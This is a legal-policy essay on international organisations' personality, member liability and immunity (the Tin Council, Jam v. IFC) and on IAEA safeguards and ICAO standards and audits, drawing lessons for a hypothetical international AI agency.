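Lord Oliver used the treaty to confirm that the Council was a separate person, which helped the members, but refused to use it to decide whether they were liable. He explained that judges may consult a treaty to clarify doubtful words in legislation, but not to add a liability not found in the legislation. His approach looks lopsided but is consistent, though it is hard on anyone dealing with an organisation whose members have made their promises only to each other. He also thought that the treaty, if he could have applied it,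 would have counted against the creditors, because it limited what members owed and made them owe it to the Council.

An earlier tin treaty had said that the Council's borrowing would place no obligation on a member without its consent. The sixth treaty left this out, and Mallory calls its failure to deal with trading debts a fatal defect in drafting. The omission did not make the members liable in the end, but the Court of Appeal decided *J.H. Rayner (Mincing Lane) Ltd. v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988) in their favour by only two to one. Lord Justice Nourse dissented and would have made them pay.

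Only the Council's separate legal personality protected its members from liability for its debts. According to CAHDI's *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry*, a case summary in a Council of Europe database, the appeal judges regarded the tin contracts as commercial, so states liable on them would have had no immunity.

Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but called it a "grave injustice". He quoted a minister who had assured the House of Commons in 1944 that it was "inconceivable" for an international organisation to leave a British contractor without redress. He thought the governments that had funded the buffer stock should cover its debts in proportion to their contributions, but that diplomats would have to arrange this.

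Within two months, the creditors accepted £182.5 million, a little over a third of the £513 million they had claimed, and the members admitted no liability. Britain and Japan covered the remaining shortfall by offering more than their proportionate shares. A minister told the UK Parliament (1990) that the money was payable on 30 March and that Britain would contribute up to £31.79 million.

### The 2011 rules on members' responsibility

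The Lords left open what international law itself requires of members. The British lawyer Rosalyn Higgins studied the question for the Institute of International Law, a learned society. In 1995 the Institute concluded that no general rule makes states liable merely because they are members.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) take the same starting point and add exceptions. Under the conditions in Articles 58 to 60, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps an organisation to break international law, or directs or coerces it to do so. Voting and taking part under the organisation's own rules do not in themselves count as helping or directing. Under Article 61, a member is responsible if it uses the organisation to get around one of its own obligations. Under Article 62, a member is also responsible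 if it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party or has led that party to rely on its responsibility. Responsibility under Article 62 is presumed to be subsidiary, so it arises only when the organisation does not pay.

The tin creditors would probably have gained little from Article 62. The chairman had warned the members themselves that they would have to pay, while the Bank of England had told the exchange the opposite. The articles also deal with breaches of international law, and failing to pay a London broker is not normally such a breach.

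Article 40 is more useful to treaty drafters. It requires members to take any steps required by the organisation's rules so that it can pay for its wrongs, but it adds no duties beyond those rules. The articles are also not a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) commended them to governments and left open whether states should ever adopt them.

### Narrower immunity in the United States

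An injured party may also have trouble suing the organisation itself. In the United States, a 1945 law gives international organisations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments have. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity at the time, but a 1976 statute allows suits over their commercial activities and certain other matters.

A lawsuit over a coal-fired power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat raised the question of which standard applied. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private business, had financed the plant. Farmers and fishermen who said the plant had harmed them sued the IFC in Washington, according to *SCOTUS Opinion*, a note by the law firm Jackson & Campbell. The IFC argued that it had full immunity under the 1945 standard.

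In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al., Petitioners v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled against the IFC by seven votes to one. It read "same immunity" to mean that organisations' immunity changes with the law on foreign governments' immunity, so organisations have only the immunity those governments have today. As Perkins and Pei (2019) point out in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, this overturned decades of precedent. Justice Breyer dissented, giving more weight to the statute's history, purposes and consequences.

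The majority added that an organisation's founding treaty can provide for more immunity if its work requires it. The farmers and fishermen still lost in 2021, when an appeals court held that the IFC was immune because their case centred on conduct in India rather than commercial activity in the United States.

### A wrongful halt and a leaked model

Suppose the thirty-member AI agency has the power to order a company to pause a training run, as some draft treaties provide. The agency misreads a test result and halts a run for six weeks while the company pays for idle chips. Separately, an agency inspector copies another company's model weights to an unprotected laptop, and thieves steal and publish them.

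If the agency is a separate legal person, both companies must first bring their claims against it. Its immunity will normally block those claims in the host state. In American courts, the outcome depends partly on whether the United States has joined. If it has, and the president has brought the agency under the 1945 law, then after *Jam* the agency has the same immunity as a foreign government unless its treaty gives it more. Ordering a halt is regulation rather than commerce, so the first company would probably fail. The second has a better chance, because American law allows some suits over careless acts that cause damage inside the country. If the United States has not joined, the 1945 law gives the agency no immunity. Mallory reports that a New York court refused the Tin Council immunity in 1988 partly because the United States was not a member.

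Neither company could make the members pay merely because they are members. A company would need further grounds, such as evidence that one member had used the agency to escape a promise to protect foreign investors. Even then, the company's home government would usually have to bring the claim. It might be easier to sue a national regulator that carried out the halt, in the courts of the regulator's own country.

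Higgins thought that member states would probably be liable if an organisation had no separate personality. The tin traders could then have overcome the states' immunity, because buying metal is commercial. Ordering a halt is not, so foreign states would probably keep their immunity against the companies, which would do best to sue the host government in its own courts. Lord Templeman foresaw in the tin case that every creditor would collect in full from Britain, which would then have to negotiate with the other members for their shares, with no court to make them pay. If the agency were a subsidiary organ of the UN, the companies would have to claim against the UN, which has its own immunity.

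A clause waiving the agency's immunity would let the companies bring their claims before a court or arbitrator, but it would not guarantee payment, as J. H. Rayner found. The waiver would also have to cover enforcement, because under the UN's 1947 convention on specialised agencies, waiving immunity from a lawsuit does not let the winner seize the agency's property.

A compensation fund would supply the money. The tin treaty came close to creating one. If the Council could not meet its obligations to staff when the treaty ended, it had to raise extra contributions, but no similar clause covered the traders and banks. An AI treaty could extend this obligation to cover companies the agency has harmed, and Article 40 could then apply to it. But a promise of future contributions could fail in an English court for the same reason as the tin claims, unless Parliament enacted it. It would be safer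 for the agency to collect the money in advance.

The usual argument for shielding members from liability is that states will not otherwise join. A small state that pays one per cent of the budget could face a claim for the whole value of a leaked model. Members facing such claims might also insist on approving every halt themselves, and the agency would lose its independence. The tin case offers some support for this argument. The members rejected an early rescue plan partly because it came close to admitting liability, yet later paid £182.5 million without an admission. That suggests governments object more to open-ended liability than to paying, and might accept a fund with a fixed limit. However, a company whose losses exceeded the limit would not be fully compensated.

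The objection to shielding members from an organisation's debts is that members choose the policy and outsiders bear the loss. Lord Templeman answered that people who deal with a corporation without asking for guarantees or security do so at their peril. That is fair to the banks, which had taken tin worth 125 per cent of their loans as security and could have asked for guarantees as well. It is not fair to a company that never chose to deal with the agency and had to obey its order or admit its inspector. A treaty could therefore shield members from claims by the agency's lenders and suppliers but still make them pay into a fund for companies harmed by its compulsory powers. The fund should be separate from the operating budget, or the agency might hesitate to halt a dangerous training run because it could not afford the compensation if it was wrong.

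## The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection powers

The International Atomic Energy Agency has sent out inspectors for more than sixty years, and people who want an "IAEA for AI" usually have these inspectors in mind. But the Agency's founding treaty alone gives it the right to inspect almost no one. Its access comes from further agreements that each state signs separately. When those agreements proved too weak in the 1990s, the Agency's staff had to work out which additional measures they already allowed and which would need new consent from states.

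### What the Statute allows

The IAEA Statute, the Agency's constituent instrument, opened for signature on 26 October 1956. Article II gives the Agency two objectives: to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. The second objective covers only assistance that the Agency gives, requests, supervises or controls, and does not mention stopping the spread of nuclear weapons in general.

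Article III of the Agency's Statute lists seven functions, most of which concern promotion, such as assisting research, supplying materials and training scientists. Inspection comes under the fifth function, safeguards, which are the accounting checks, cameras, seals and visits that show whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The Agency may apply safeguards to anything it has supplied or arranged and, if the states involved ask, to a deal between states or to a state's own nuclear activities.

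Article XII of the Agency's Statute gives inspectors broad powers. They may examine the design of a reactor, require operating records, and have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material. They may also question anyone whose job involves the material. But the article's opening words limit all these rights to the Agency's own projects and to arrangements whose parties have requested safeguards. Article III also requires the Agency to respect the sovereign rights of states, subject to the Statute and to its agreements with them.

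A state can therefore join the Agency, vote in it and send scientists on its courses without ever admitting an inspector. The drafters did not expect this to matter much, because they thought members would obtain nuclear material through the Agency and accept inspection as a condition. Article IX lets members deliver uranium and plutonium to the Agency's depots for other members to use. In practice, the supplier countries mostly preferred to deal with their customers directly, so little material passed through the Agency and the inspection powers in Article XII had little to apply to.

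Article XV of the Statute, the clause on leases and lawsuits, does not expressly give the Agency international legal personality, and it leaves the details of capacity and immunity to separate agreements. Other articles imply that the Agency has this personality, since Article XI requires it to make an agreement with every state that receives a project and Article XVI authorises agreements with the UN. Every safeguards agreement also depends on it, because each is a treaty with the Agency as a party.

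### Safeguards agreements

The duty to accept inspectors came from another treaty, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The NPT requires its members, apart from five recognised nuclear-weapon states, to sign agreements with the Agency accepting safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It left the Statute unchanged but obliged those members to make the request that Article III had left to their choice.

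Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 15 May 1974, is typical. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location under it. Iran must give the Agency accounting reports on its nuclear material, design information on its plants, and enough access to check both. Under Article 19, the Agency's 35-member Board of Governors may find that the Agency cannot verify that Iran has not diverted material.

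An inspection in a country like Iran requires consent at several points. The Statute allows the Agency to apply safeguards, the NPT obliges the state to accept them, and the safeguards agreement sets what inspectors may see. A state can limit inspections by staying out of the NPT, as India, Israel and Pakistan have, and accepting inspectors only at particular facilities. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian plants to open to inspection. A comprehensive agreement, which covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, normally lasts only while the state remains in the NPT, and the state may leave on three months' notice.

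### Iraq, North Korea and special inspections

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared and found nothing wrong, but they hardly checked whether the declarations were complete. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave them far wider access, and they discovered a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium, parts of it in buildings near the ones they had been visiting.

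This could have happened because the Agency lacked legal authority or because it failed to use the authority it had. The comprehensive agreements apply to all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, whether or not the state has declared it. They also provide for special inspections, in which the Agency asks for access to additional places because the state has given it inadequate information. The Agency had not used this clause to look for hidden plants, but in February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that it could. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996) describes a series of Board decisions, beginning in 1992, which reaffirmed that safeguards must cover both "correctness" and "completeness".

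The word "reaffirmed" in the Board's decision mattered because inspectors had looked only at declared material for two decades. A state hiding nuclear material could have argued that this practice showed the limits of their powers. The decision made that argument much harder to make, and it did not require a new treaty.

The Board also changed when states must send design information for new plants. The deadline had normally been 180 days before a plant first received nuclear material. Under the new rule, known as modified Code 3.1, the duty starts when the state decides to build. The rule is part of the technical arrangements attached to each safeguards agreement, so each state had to accept it separately.

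North Korea soon tested the Agency's power to make special inspections. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear centre suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the Agency's Director General, requested a special inspection of two sites there that seemed to hold nuclear waste. The Board supported him after seeing American satellite photographs. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. The Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which called on the country to cooperate but imposed no penalty. North Korea later suspended its withdrawal, but the Agency did not get its special inspection.

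The refusal did little damage to the legal case for special inspections, since the Board had treated the request as valid and the refusal as a breach. But it showed how little the Agency could do next. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Agency supplies information to its members and to the Security Council, which decides on sanctions or force. The Statute does let the Agency cut off its own assistance and suspend a member's privileges, but these are weak threats against a state that wants a bomb. The Agency seems not to have demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state since. It did not demand one even from Syria, which refused repeated requests for further access after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007.

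### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

In December 1993 the Agency's staff, the Secretariat, began a review of the whole safeguards system and gave themselves two years, hence the name "Programme 93+2". They assessed the cost, usefulness and legal basis of each possible measure. In June 1995 they presented the results in two parts. Part 1 contained the measures that the Secretariat believed it could take under existing authority, and Part 2 contained those that needed "complementary authority", meaning new consent from states.

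The sorting followed the wording of the comprehensive agreements, which tie most of an inspector's rights to nuclear material and to agreed points in declared plants. The table gives examples, with the Part 2 measures as they stood in the final text.

| Measure | Group | Why it fell there |
|---|---|---|
| Swabbing surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium at enrichment plants and in shielded laboratories | Existing authority | Inspectors already had access to these places and could take samples |
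| Routine inspections without notice at declared plants | Existing authority | The agreements already allowed the Agency to make some routine visits unannounced |
| Cameras and seals that report to Vienna by satellite | Existing authority | The agreements already allowed cameras and seals, and the new ones only sent their data further |
| Questions about closed plants and plants that never received material | Existing authority | States already owed a full account of their material, and the answers help to check it |
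| Reports on research that uses no nuclear material | Fresh consent | Duties to report attached to the material |
| Reports on factories that make centrifuge parts | Fresh consent | A factory can make these parts without holding any uranium |
| Access to any building on a nuclear site, at 24 hours' notice or sometimes two | Fresh consent | Routine inspectors could go only to the agreed points |
| Swabbing at places with no declared material | Fresh consent | Inspectors had no routine right to be there |

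The International Atomic Energy Agency's existing powers covered swabbing only where its inspectors already had a right of access, although the technique was the same everywhere.

The Secretariat itself decided which measures fell within the Agency's existing authority and put them in Part 1 of its plan. The Board took note of Part 1, which is weaker than approving it, on the understanding that the staff would consult members and resolve their concerns. Some governors had already expressed reservations about particular measures. The IAEA report shows that work still went ahead quickly. By mid-1996 two digital cameras and an electronic seal were sending data to Vienna from a vault in Switzerland, inspectors had taken their first samples, and the staff were testing no-notice visits at a plant that made reactor fuel. Even measures within existing authority needed some help from governments.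 The Agency sent a questionnaire about national accounting systems to 59 states and two regional bodies, and had received 25 replies by the end of July.

The Agency could have argued that the Part 2 measures were implied powers. Members had told it to check that declarations were complete, and it could hardly do that without knowing who made centrifuges. On a generous reading of the International Court's 1949 test, such access was essential to its duties. But Judge Hackworth's point about detailed clauses would have counted against this argument, because the safeguards agreements already set out exactly where inspectors could go. An implied power would also have been of little practical use, because a government that disputed it could refuse inspectors entry. With a new text, the governments that signed would at least have agreed what their officials must do when inspectors arrived.

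The Agency therefore asked states to agree to Part 2. The Board was still divided over several of the measures in March 1996. In June it set up a drafting committee open to all members, and 61 states attended the first meetings in July. The negotiators had to protect commercial secrets and respect national constitutions. Suzanna van Moyland (1996), in *The IAEA's Safeguards Programme '93+2'*, expected another session of almost two weeks in January 1997. The Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997. It lets a state arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment, so that inspectors can answer their question without seeing everything in the room.

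The Protocol is optional. More than 140 states have brought one into force, which is a good result given that it allows foreign officials into factories. However, the states that worried the Board most had the least reason to sign, and by asking for consent, the Agency more or less conceded that it could not require states to accept the Protocol.

The Additional Protocol would bind Iran as a treaty only if Iran ratified it. Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 and applied it for two periods, but never ratified it and stopped applying it in February 2021. In its 2026 report, the IAEA treats Iran's failure to follow modified Code 3.1 as a breach of the safeguards agreement, but criticises Iran's failure to apply the Protocol only as contrary to resolutions of the Security Council and its Board of Governors.

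### Nuclear security

In other areas, the Agency's work has grown considerably without any new consent. It now helps states protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage, a field called nuclear security. Article III of the Statute does not mention this work. The closest passage is in Article IX, which requires the Agency to guard material in its own depots against unauthorised removal, sabotage and "forcible seizure", but does not cover helping states guard their own material.

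The Agency published its first recommendations on physical protection in the 1970s. In 1995 it began a database of smuggling incidents and started sending expert teams to review security at nuclear plants when governments invited them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Board approved a full nuclear security plan and a fund to pay for it. Members did not amend the Statute for any of this. They have amended it only three times, always to change the make-up of the Board.

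The legal case for the Agency's nuclear security work would probably start with the first function in Article III, which lets the Agency perform "any operation or service useful in" the peaceful application of atomic energy. Guarding a reactor is useful in running one. The work also raises few problems under the principle of speciality, because it stays within the nuclear field. But the main reason for the lack of objections is that the work imposes no obligations. Governments choose whether to follow the recommendations and whether to invite a team, and voluntary contributions pay for much of the programme. When states wanted binding duties to protect nuclear material, they put them in a separate convention, which opened for signature in 1980, and extended it with an amendment in 2005. Each state had to ratify both for itself.

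An AI agency could expect to be in much the same position as the IAEA. If it were set up to evaluate models, it could probably also advise governments on protecting model weights from theft, even if its treaty did not mention security. But it could not inspect a company's security measures without the consent of that company's government.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

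Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on procedures for resuming inspections. In November, the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding information, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement that day. Its foreign minister blamed the resolution. This explanation is not very convincing, because the Agency had reported a week earlier that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

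The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. Bomb damage cannot fully explain this, because in the months before its report of 4 June 2026 the IAEA also had no access to ten other facilities that it listed as unaffected by the strikes of June 2025. Iran has given the Agency a broader reason, that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In August the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites without an agreed protocol for wartime conditions, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

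The Agency has used most of its legal means. In June 2026 the Board again found Iran in breach, this time for refusing access after the strikes. On 9 September it voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. A similar report in 2006 led to binding demands and then to sanctions. Russia and China voted against the 2026 report, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because both can veto it. The Agency had the same legal powers in 2006 and 2026, but the Council's permanent members had changed how they regarded Iran.

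Diplomacy has not yet restored access. After the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war in June 2026, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Five months later, four Western governments told the Board that the Agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). Iran rejected the demands for inspections again at the end of November (Deccan Chronicle, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026).

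The uranium figures are probably the best measure of what the inspectors had achieved. The Agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. The Agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but it now cannot say how much Iran has or where it is. Commercial satellite images, which the Agency can use without anyone's permission, have shown vehicles near a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, but they cannot show what is inside the tunnel.

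Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran told the Agency about it in June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began. The Agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). Under modified Code 3.1, Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it, but it had stopped following that rule four years earlier.

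Iran is an extreme case, since few treaties would keep inspectors at work under aerial bombardment, but it is useful evidence because the legal position was so clear. The safeguards agreement did not get inspectors into any of the bombed sites. It did give the Board grounds for its votes and oblige Iran to explain its refusal, and it is the reason Iran still says it has a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions permit.

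### Whether the model suits AI

Several academics, companies and public figures, including the UN Secretary-General, proposed an IAEA for AI in 2023. Haydn Belfield (2024) makes the fullest case for one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes an agency that would set safety standards for the largest AI models, monitor whether developers follow them, and share the benefits of the technology. It would start with tasks such as checking that companies publish what they have promised, and inspect data centres only later. He points out that the IAEA also began small, with rules for research reactors and small power plants.

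Belfield replies to three criticisms of the comparison. The most important is that software is harder to inspect than nuclear material, because uranium is heavy, radioactive and hard to make, whereas an AI model is a file. He accepts that this is true of a finished model but not of the training that produces it. Training one of the largest models takes expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. He wrote that, if the trend continued, by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Such a run would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Inspectors could therefore monitor training runs much as they monitor centrifuge plants. The supply chain should also be easier to follow, since many of its steps involve only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear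 goods under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

His reply works well for finding data centres, but less well for what inspectors would do inside them. Nuclear safeguards rely on accounting, which works because uranium that leaves one place must turn up in another. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the copy. Inspectors could count chips as they count fuel rods, but the same chips can run a search engine or train a dangerous model. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since one enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but they can measure the enrichment or find traces of it on a swab long afterwards. An AI inspector would have to rely on logs, power records and special features built into chips. One technique Belfield mentions is to send coded challenges to random chips. A late response may mean that a chip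 is busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor would not learn what the run was for.

Belfield acknowledges that his proposals assume progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of computing power. He says they would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced that need, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites. The nuclear record suggests that such changes would pose a legal problem as well as a technical one. Safeguards agreements attached duties to nuclear material, so the Agency needed states to consent again before it could ask about workshops that made centrifuges. An AI treaty that attached duties to training runs above a certain size would miss whatever developers learned to do below it, and closing that gap could require a separate protocol. After the discoveries in Iraq, the Agency took six years to reach an agreed text, which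 states then still had to ratify.

Article XX of the IAEA Statute defines the special materials that safeguards cover and lets the Board add others to the list. An AI agency's board could have a similar power to lower a computing threshold or add a type of chip. Such a clause would let the board enlarge a category that states had accepted, but not create a new one, such as research staff or algorithms.

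Another criticism is that governments broadly agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 and do not agree about AI. Belfield answers that testing models will produce the evidence that governments lack. A further answer is that the states that founded the Agency had not agreed to general inspections either. They agreed on an organisation that could inspect if asked, and most requests came after the NPT. Founders of an AI agency could likewise leave inspection to later agreements, at the risk that those agreements are never made and the agency only runs conferences and training courses.

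Belfield defends the IAEA against critics who call it a failure, citing its success in building consensus and detecting breaches. He wrote before the 2025 strikes on Iran, and events there have since weakened his case, though perhaps less than it first appears. The Agency had a close estimate of the size of Iran's stockpile until the bombing started, but afterwards it lacked access. Wasil and colleagues draw a similar lesson about access from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union kept a weapons programme secret under that treaty until defectors revealed it.

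Secrets would be harder to protect in AI inspections than in nuclear ones. The Statute forbids the Agency's staff to disclose industrial secrets, and managed access prevents them from seeing some secrets at all. Even so, Iran raised the confidentiality of the Agency's work in 2026, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. A nuclear inspector who breaks the rules can pass on a drawing or a location but cannot carry away a tonne of uranium, whereas an AI inspector with access to model weights could take the dangerous model itself. An AI treaty should therefore let inspectors run tests on the developer's own machines without giving them a copy of the model.

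The biggest difference may be who has to accept inspection. The NPT exempts the five states that already had nuclear weapons, but the regime could still be useful because its main aim was to stop other states from acquiring them. A few states, above all the United States and China, train most of the largest AI models, so an AI agency that exempted the leaders would have little to inspect. Belfield proposes access to advanced chips as an incentive, with states allowed to import them only if the agency had certified their regulation. This revives the 1956 bargain of supply in return for inspection, but also binds the suppliers, which avoids the weakness that undid the original. The incentive should work on countries that buy their chips abroad, but a country that can make good enough chips at home would have much less reason to let inspectors in.

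## The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards, safety audits and dispute rulings

The IAEA had to ask each state to sign a new text before it could extend its inspections. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN specialised agency in Montreal with 193 member states, can issue new rules for all of them by a vote of its Council, a committee of states elected by all members. The Council can also judge disputes between members. ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, grants both powers. The treaty does not mention safety audits, which have probably done more than anything else to change how governments supervise their airlines.

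### Legal capacity under Article 47

Governments signed the Chicago Convention on 7 December 1944. Article 47, as it appears in the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), gives ICAO the legal capacity it needs for its functions in every member state, with no exceptions. It also requires states to grant "full juridical personality", but only "wherever compatible with the constitution and laws of the State concerned". A government whose law does not recognize a foreign body as a full legal person must therefore still let ICAO rent an office and sue a supplier, but it need not change its constitution to grant ICAO full personality.

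The drafters seem to have regarded this as standard wording. Lawphil's *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* has almost the same clause for the provisional organisation that operated until the Convention took effect in 1947. The Convention similarly qualifies staff immunities, which states must grant only "so far as possible" under their constitutional procedures.

The exception for national law in the second sentence of Article 47 now matters less than it did. The UN's 1947 convention on specialised agencies gives them juridical personality without any such exception, so only states that have not joined that convention in respect of ICAO can still rely on the Article 47 exception.

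Article 47 does not confer international legal personality on ICAO, and the best evidence that ICAO has it is that other clauses would make no sense without it. Article 64 lets ICAO make arrangements with a general peace organisation, in practice the UN, and Article 65 lets the Council make agreements with other international bodies. Dobbert notes that Jean Carroz cited both articles as examples of clauses authorising an organisation to make agreements. Article 71 also lets the Council agree with a state to run that state's airports.

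### How a standard takes effect

Article 37 lists eleven subjects on which ICAO must adopt standards, including pilots' licences, airworthiness, maps and log books. It then adds other matters concerned with the "safety, regularity, and efficiency of air navigation" that may from time to time seem appropriate. ICAO can therefore add subjects without amending the treaty, provided they concern air navigation.

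A proposal normally goes first to the Air Navigation Commission, a group of technical experts whom states nominate and the Council appoints. The Council then votes. Most of its decisions need a simple majority, but Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote of the Council, at a meeting called for that purpose, to adopt a standard. The Council publishes standards in Annexes to the Convention, along with recommended practices, which are advisory. There were nineteen Annexes by 2013.

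After the vote, the Council sends the new text to every member state. It takes effect within three months, or later if the Council allows more time, unless a majority of all member states, now 97, register their disapproval first. Not responding therefore has the same effect as approving, and apparently a majority has never objected in time.

Under Article 38, a single government may notify ICAO of a "difference" if it finds a standard impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. No organ has to approve its reasons, and the Council must then inform all the other states. When the Council amends an existing standard, a state that will not change its own rules has sixty days from the amendment's adoption to give notice.

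ICAO's standards are more than recommendations, because a state must follow a standard as far as it can or announce that it will not. Their binding force was already in doubt in 1944, when Panama signed the Convention on the understanding that the Annexes were "recommendations only, and not binding obligations". One exception is the high seas, where Article 12 makes ICAO's rules of the air apply directly and a national rule cannot replace them.

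A government can opt out of an ICAO standard and keep its own rule at home, but its airlines may then be unable to fly abroad. Under Article 33, other states must recognise a pilot's licence or an aircraft's airworthiness certificate only if the requirements behind it at least match ICAO's minimum standards. If a pilot or aircraft falls short of a standard, the licence or certificate must list the shortcomings, and Article 40 then bars that pilot or aircraft from international flights unless the states on the route give permission.

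The board of the imaginary thirty-member AI agency could adopt tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way, but it would be harder to deter members from opting out. Officials can check an airliner's papers when it lands in another country, whereas people abroad can use a model over the internet or download its weights. Members would have to agree to keep out models without a recognised certificate, as one proposal for an AI certification body modelled on ICAO assumes. They could enforce this far more easily against a company selling access than against free copies.

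### The Council's duties and options

Article 54 lists fourteen things that the Council "shall" do. It must adopt standards, collect and publish information on air navigation, and report to member states any infraction of the Convention. It must also consider any matter relating to the Convention that a member refers to it. Article 55 lists five things that it "may" do, such as conducting research or setting up regional commissions. Investigating an obstacle to air navigation at a state's request is also on this second list, so the Council can decline to do it.

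The distinction affects implied powers because, under the International Court's 1949 test, such powers must be essential to an organisation's duties. It is easier to argue that the Council needs an unwritten power for something it must do than for something it may ignore. But these duties fall on the Council, and they do not necessarily require a state to help by admitting the Council's staff.

The Assembly, in which every member has one vote, can turn the Council's optional functions into duties, because Article 54 requires the Council to carry out the Assembly's directions. It may also deal with any matter within ICAO's "sphere of action" that the Convention does not assign to the Council. These clauses affect how the two organs divide ICAO's work, but they do not widen the field in which ICAO may act.

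### Safety audits

Article 38 works only if governments know how their practice differs from the standards and are willing to report it. By the early 1990s, many lacked both the knowledge and the willingness. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people, and in 1992 the United States began checking whether foreign aviation authorities met ICAO's standards. If an authority failed, American regulators restricted the airlines it oversaw. They could do this without ICAO's permission because Article 6 already required scheduled airlines to have the permission of each state they served.

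ICAO started its own safety reviews in 1996. They were voluntary and confidential, and took place only at a state's request. In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal and called for regular, mandatory audits of all states. The Assembly agreed in 1998, and the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began in January 1999. The Assembly's resolution applied the programme to all member states but required each state to consent by signing a memorandum of understanding with ICAO, so the audits were not fully mandatory.

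The auditors assess governments rather than airlines. They read a country's aviation laws, check whether its aviation authority has enough qualified inspectors, and examine how it licenses pilots and certifies airlines. They may visit an airline or airport, but mainly to see whether the authority has done its job. The first audits covered three Annexes, on licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and from 2005 they covered all the safety-related Annexes.

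The Convention has no clause on audits, but four of its provisions offer some support.

| Provision | What it allows or requires | Support for audits |
|---|---|---|
| Article 49(k) | The Assembly deals with matters not assigned to the Council | Supports a decision to run a programme, within ICAO's field |
| Article 54(i) | The Council requests, examines and publishes information | Covers questionnaires and reports better than visits |
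| Article 54(j) | The Council reports infractions to member states | Suggests that ICAO needs some way to discover infractions |
| Article 55(e) | The Council may investigate obstacles to air navigation and report on them | Closest to an audit, but a member state must ask first |

The strongest case for an implied power rests on Article 54(j), which requires the Council to report infractions. The Council cannot report those it does not know about, and a government with hardly any inspectors is unlikely to discover its own failings. Some form of checking therefore looks essential to an explicit duty under the Convention. The International Court's 1962 presumption of validity would also favour the programme, because the Assembly approved it to make flying safer.

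Judge Hackworth would probably have pointed to Article 55(e), where the drafters allowed investigations only on request. The objection is fair against an audit that ICAO imposes. It is weaker against the actual programme, because a state that signs a memorandum has come close to requesting the audit.

The audits rest on both implied power and consent. ICAO's implied power allows it to hire and pay auditors, sign the memoranda and report the findings, but it needs a state's consent to send auditors into the country. The Assembly could not have replaced that consent with a vote, since the Convention does not let it order a state to admit officials. Using a memorandum also avoids any doubt about whether ICAO can make a treaty on audits, which arises because Articles 64 and 65 cover only agreements with other organisations.

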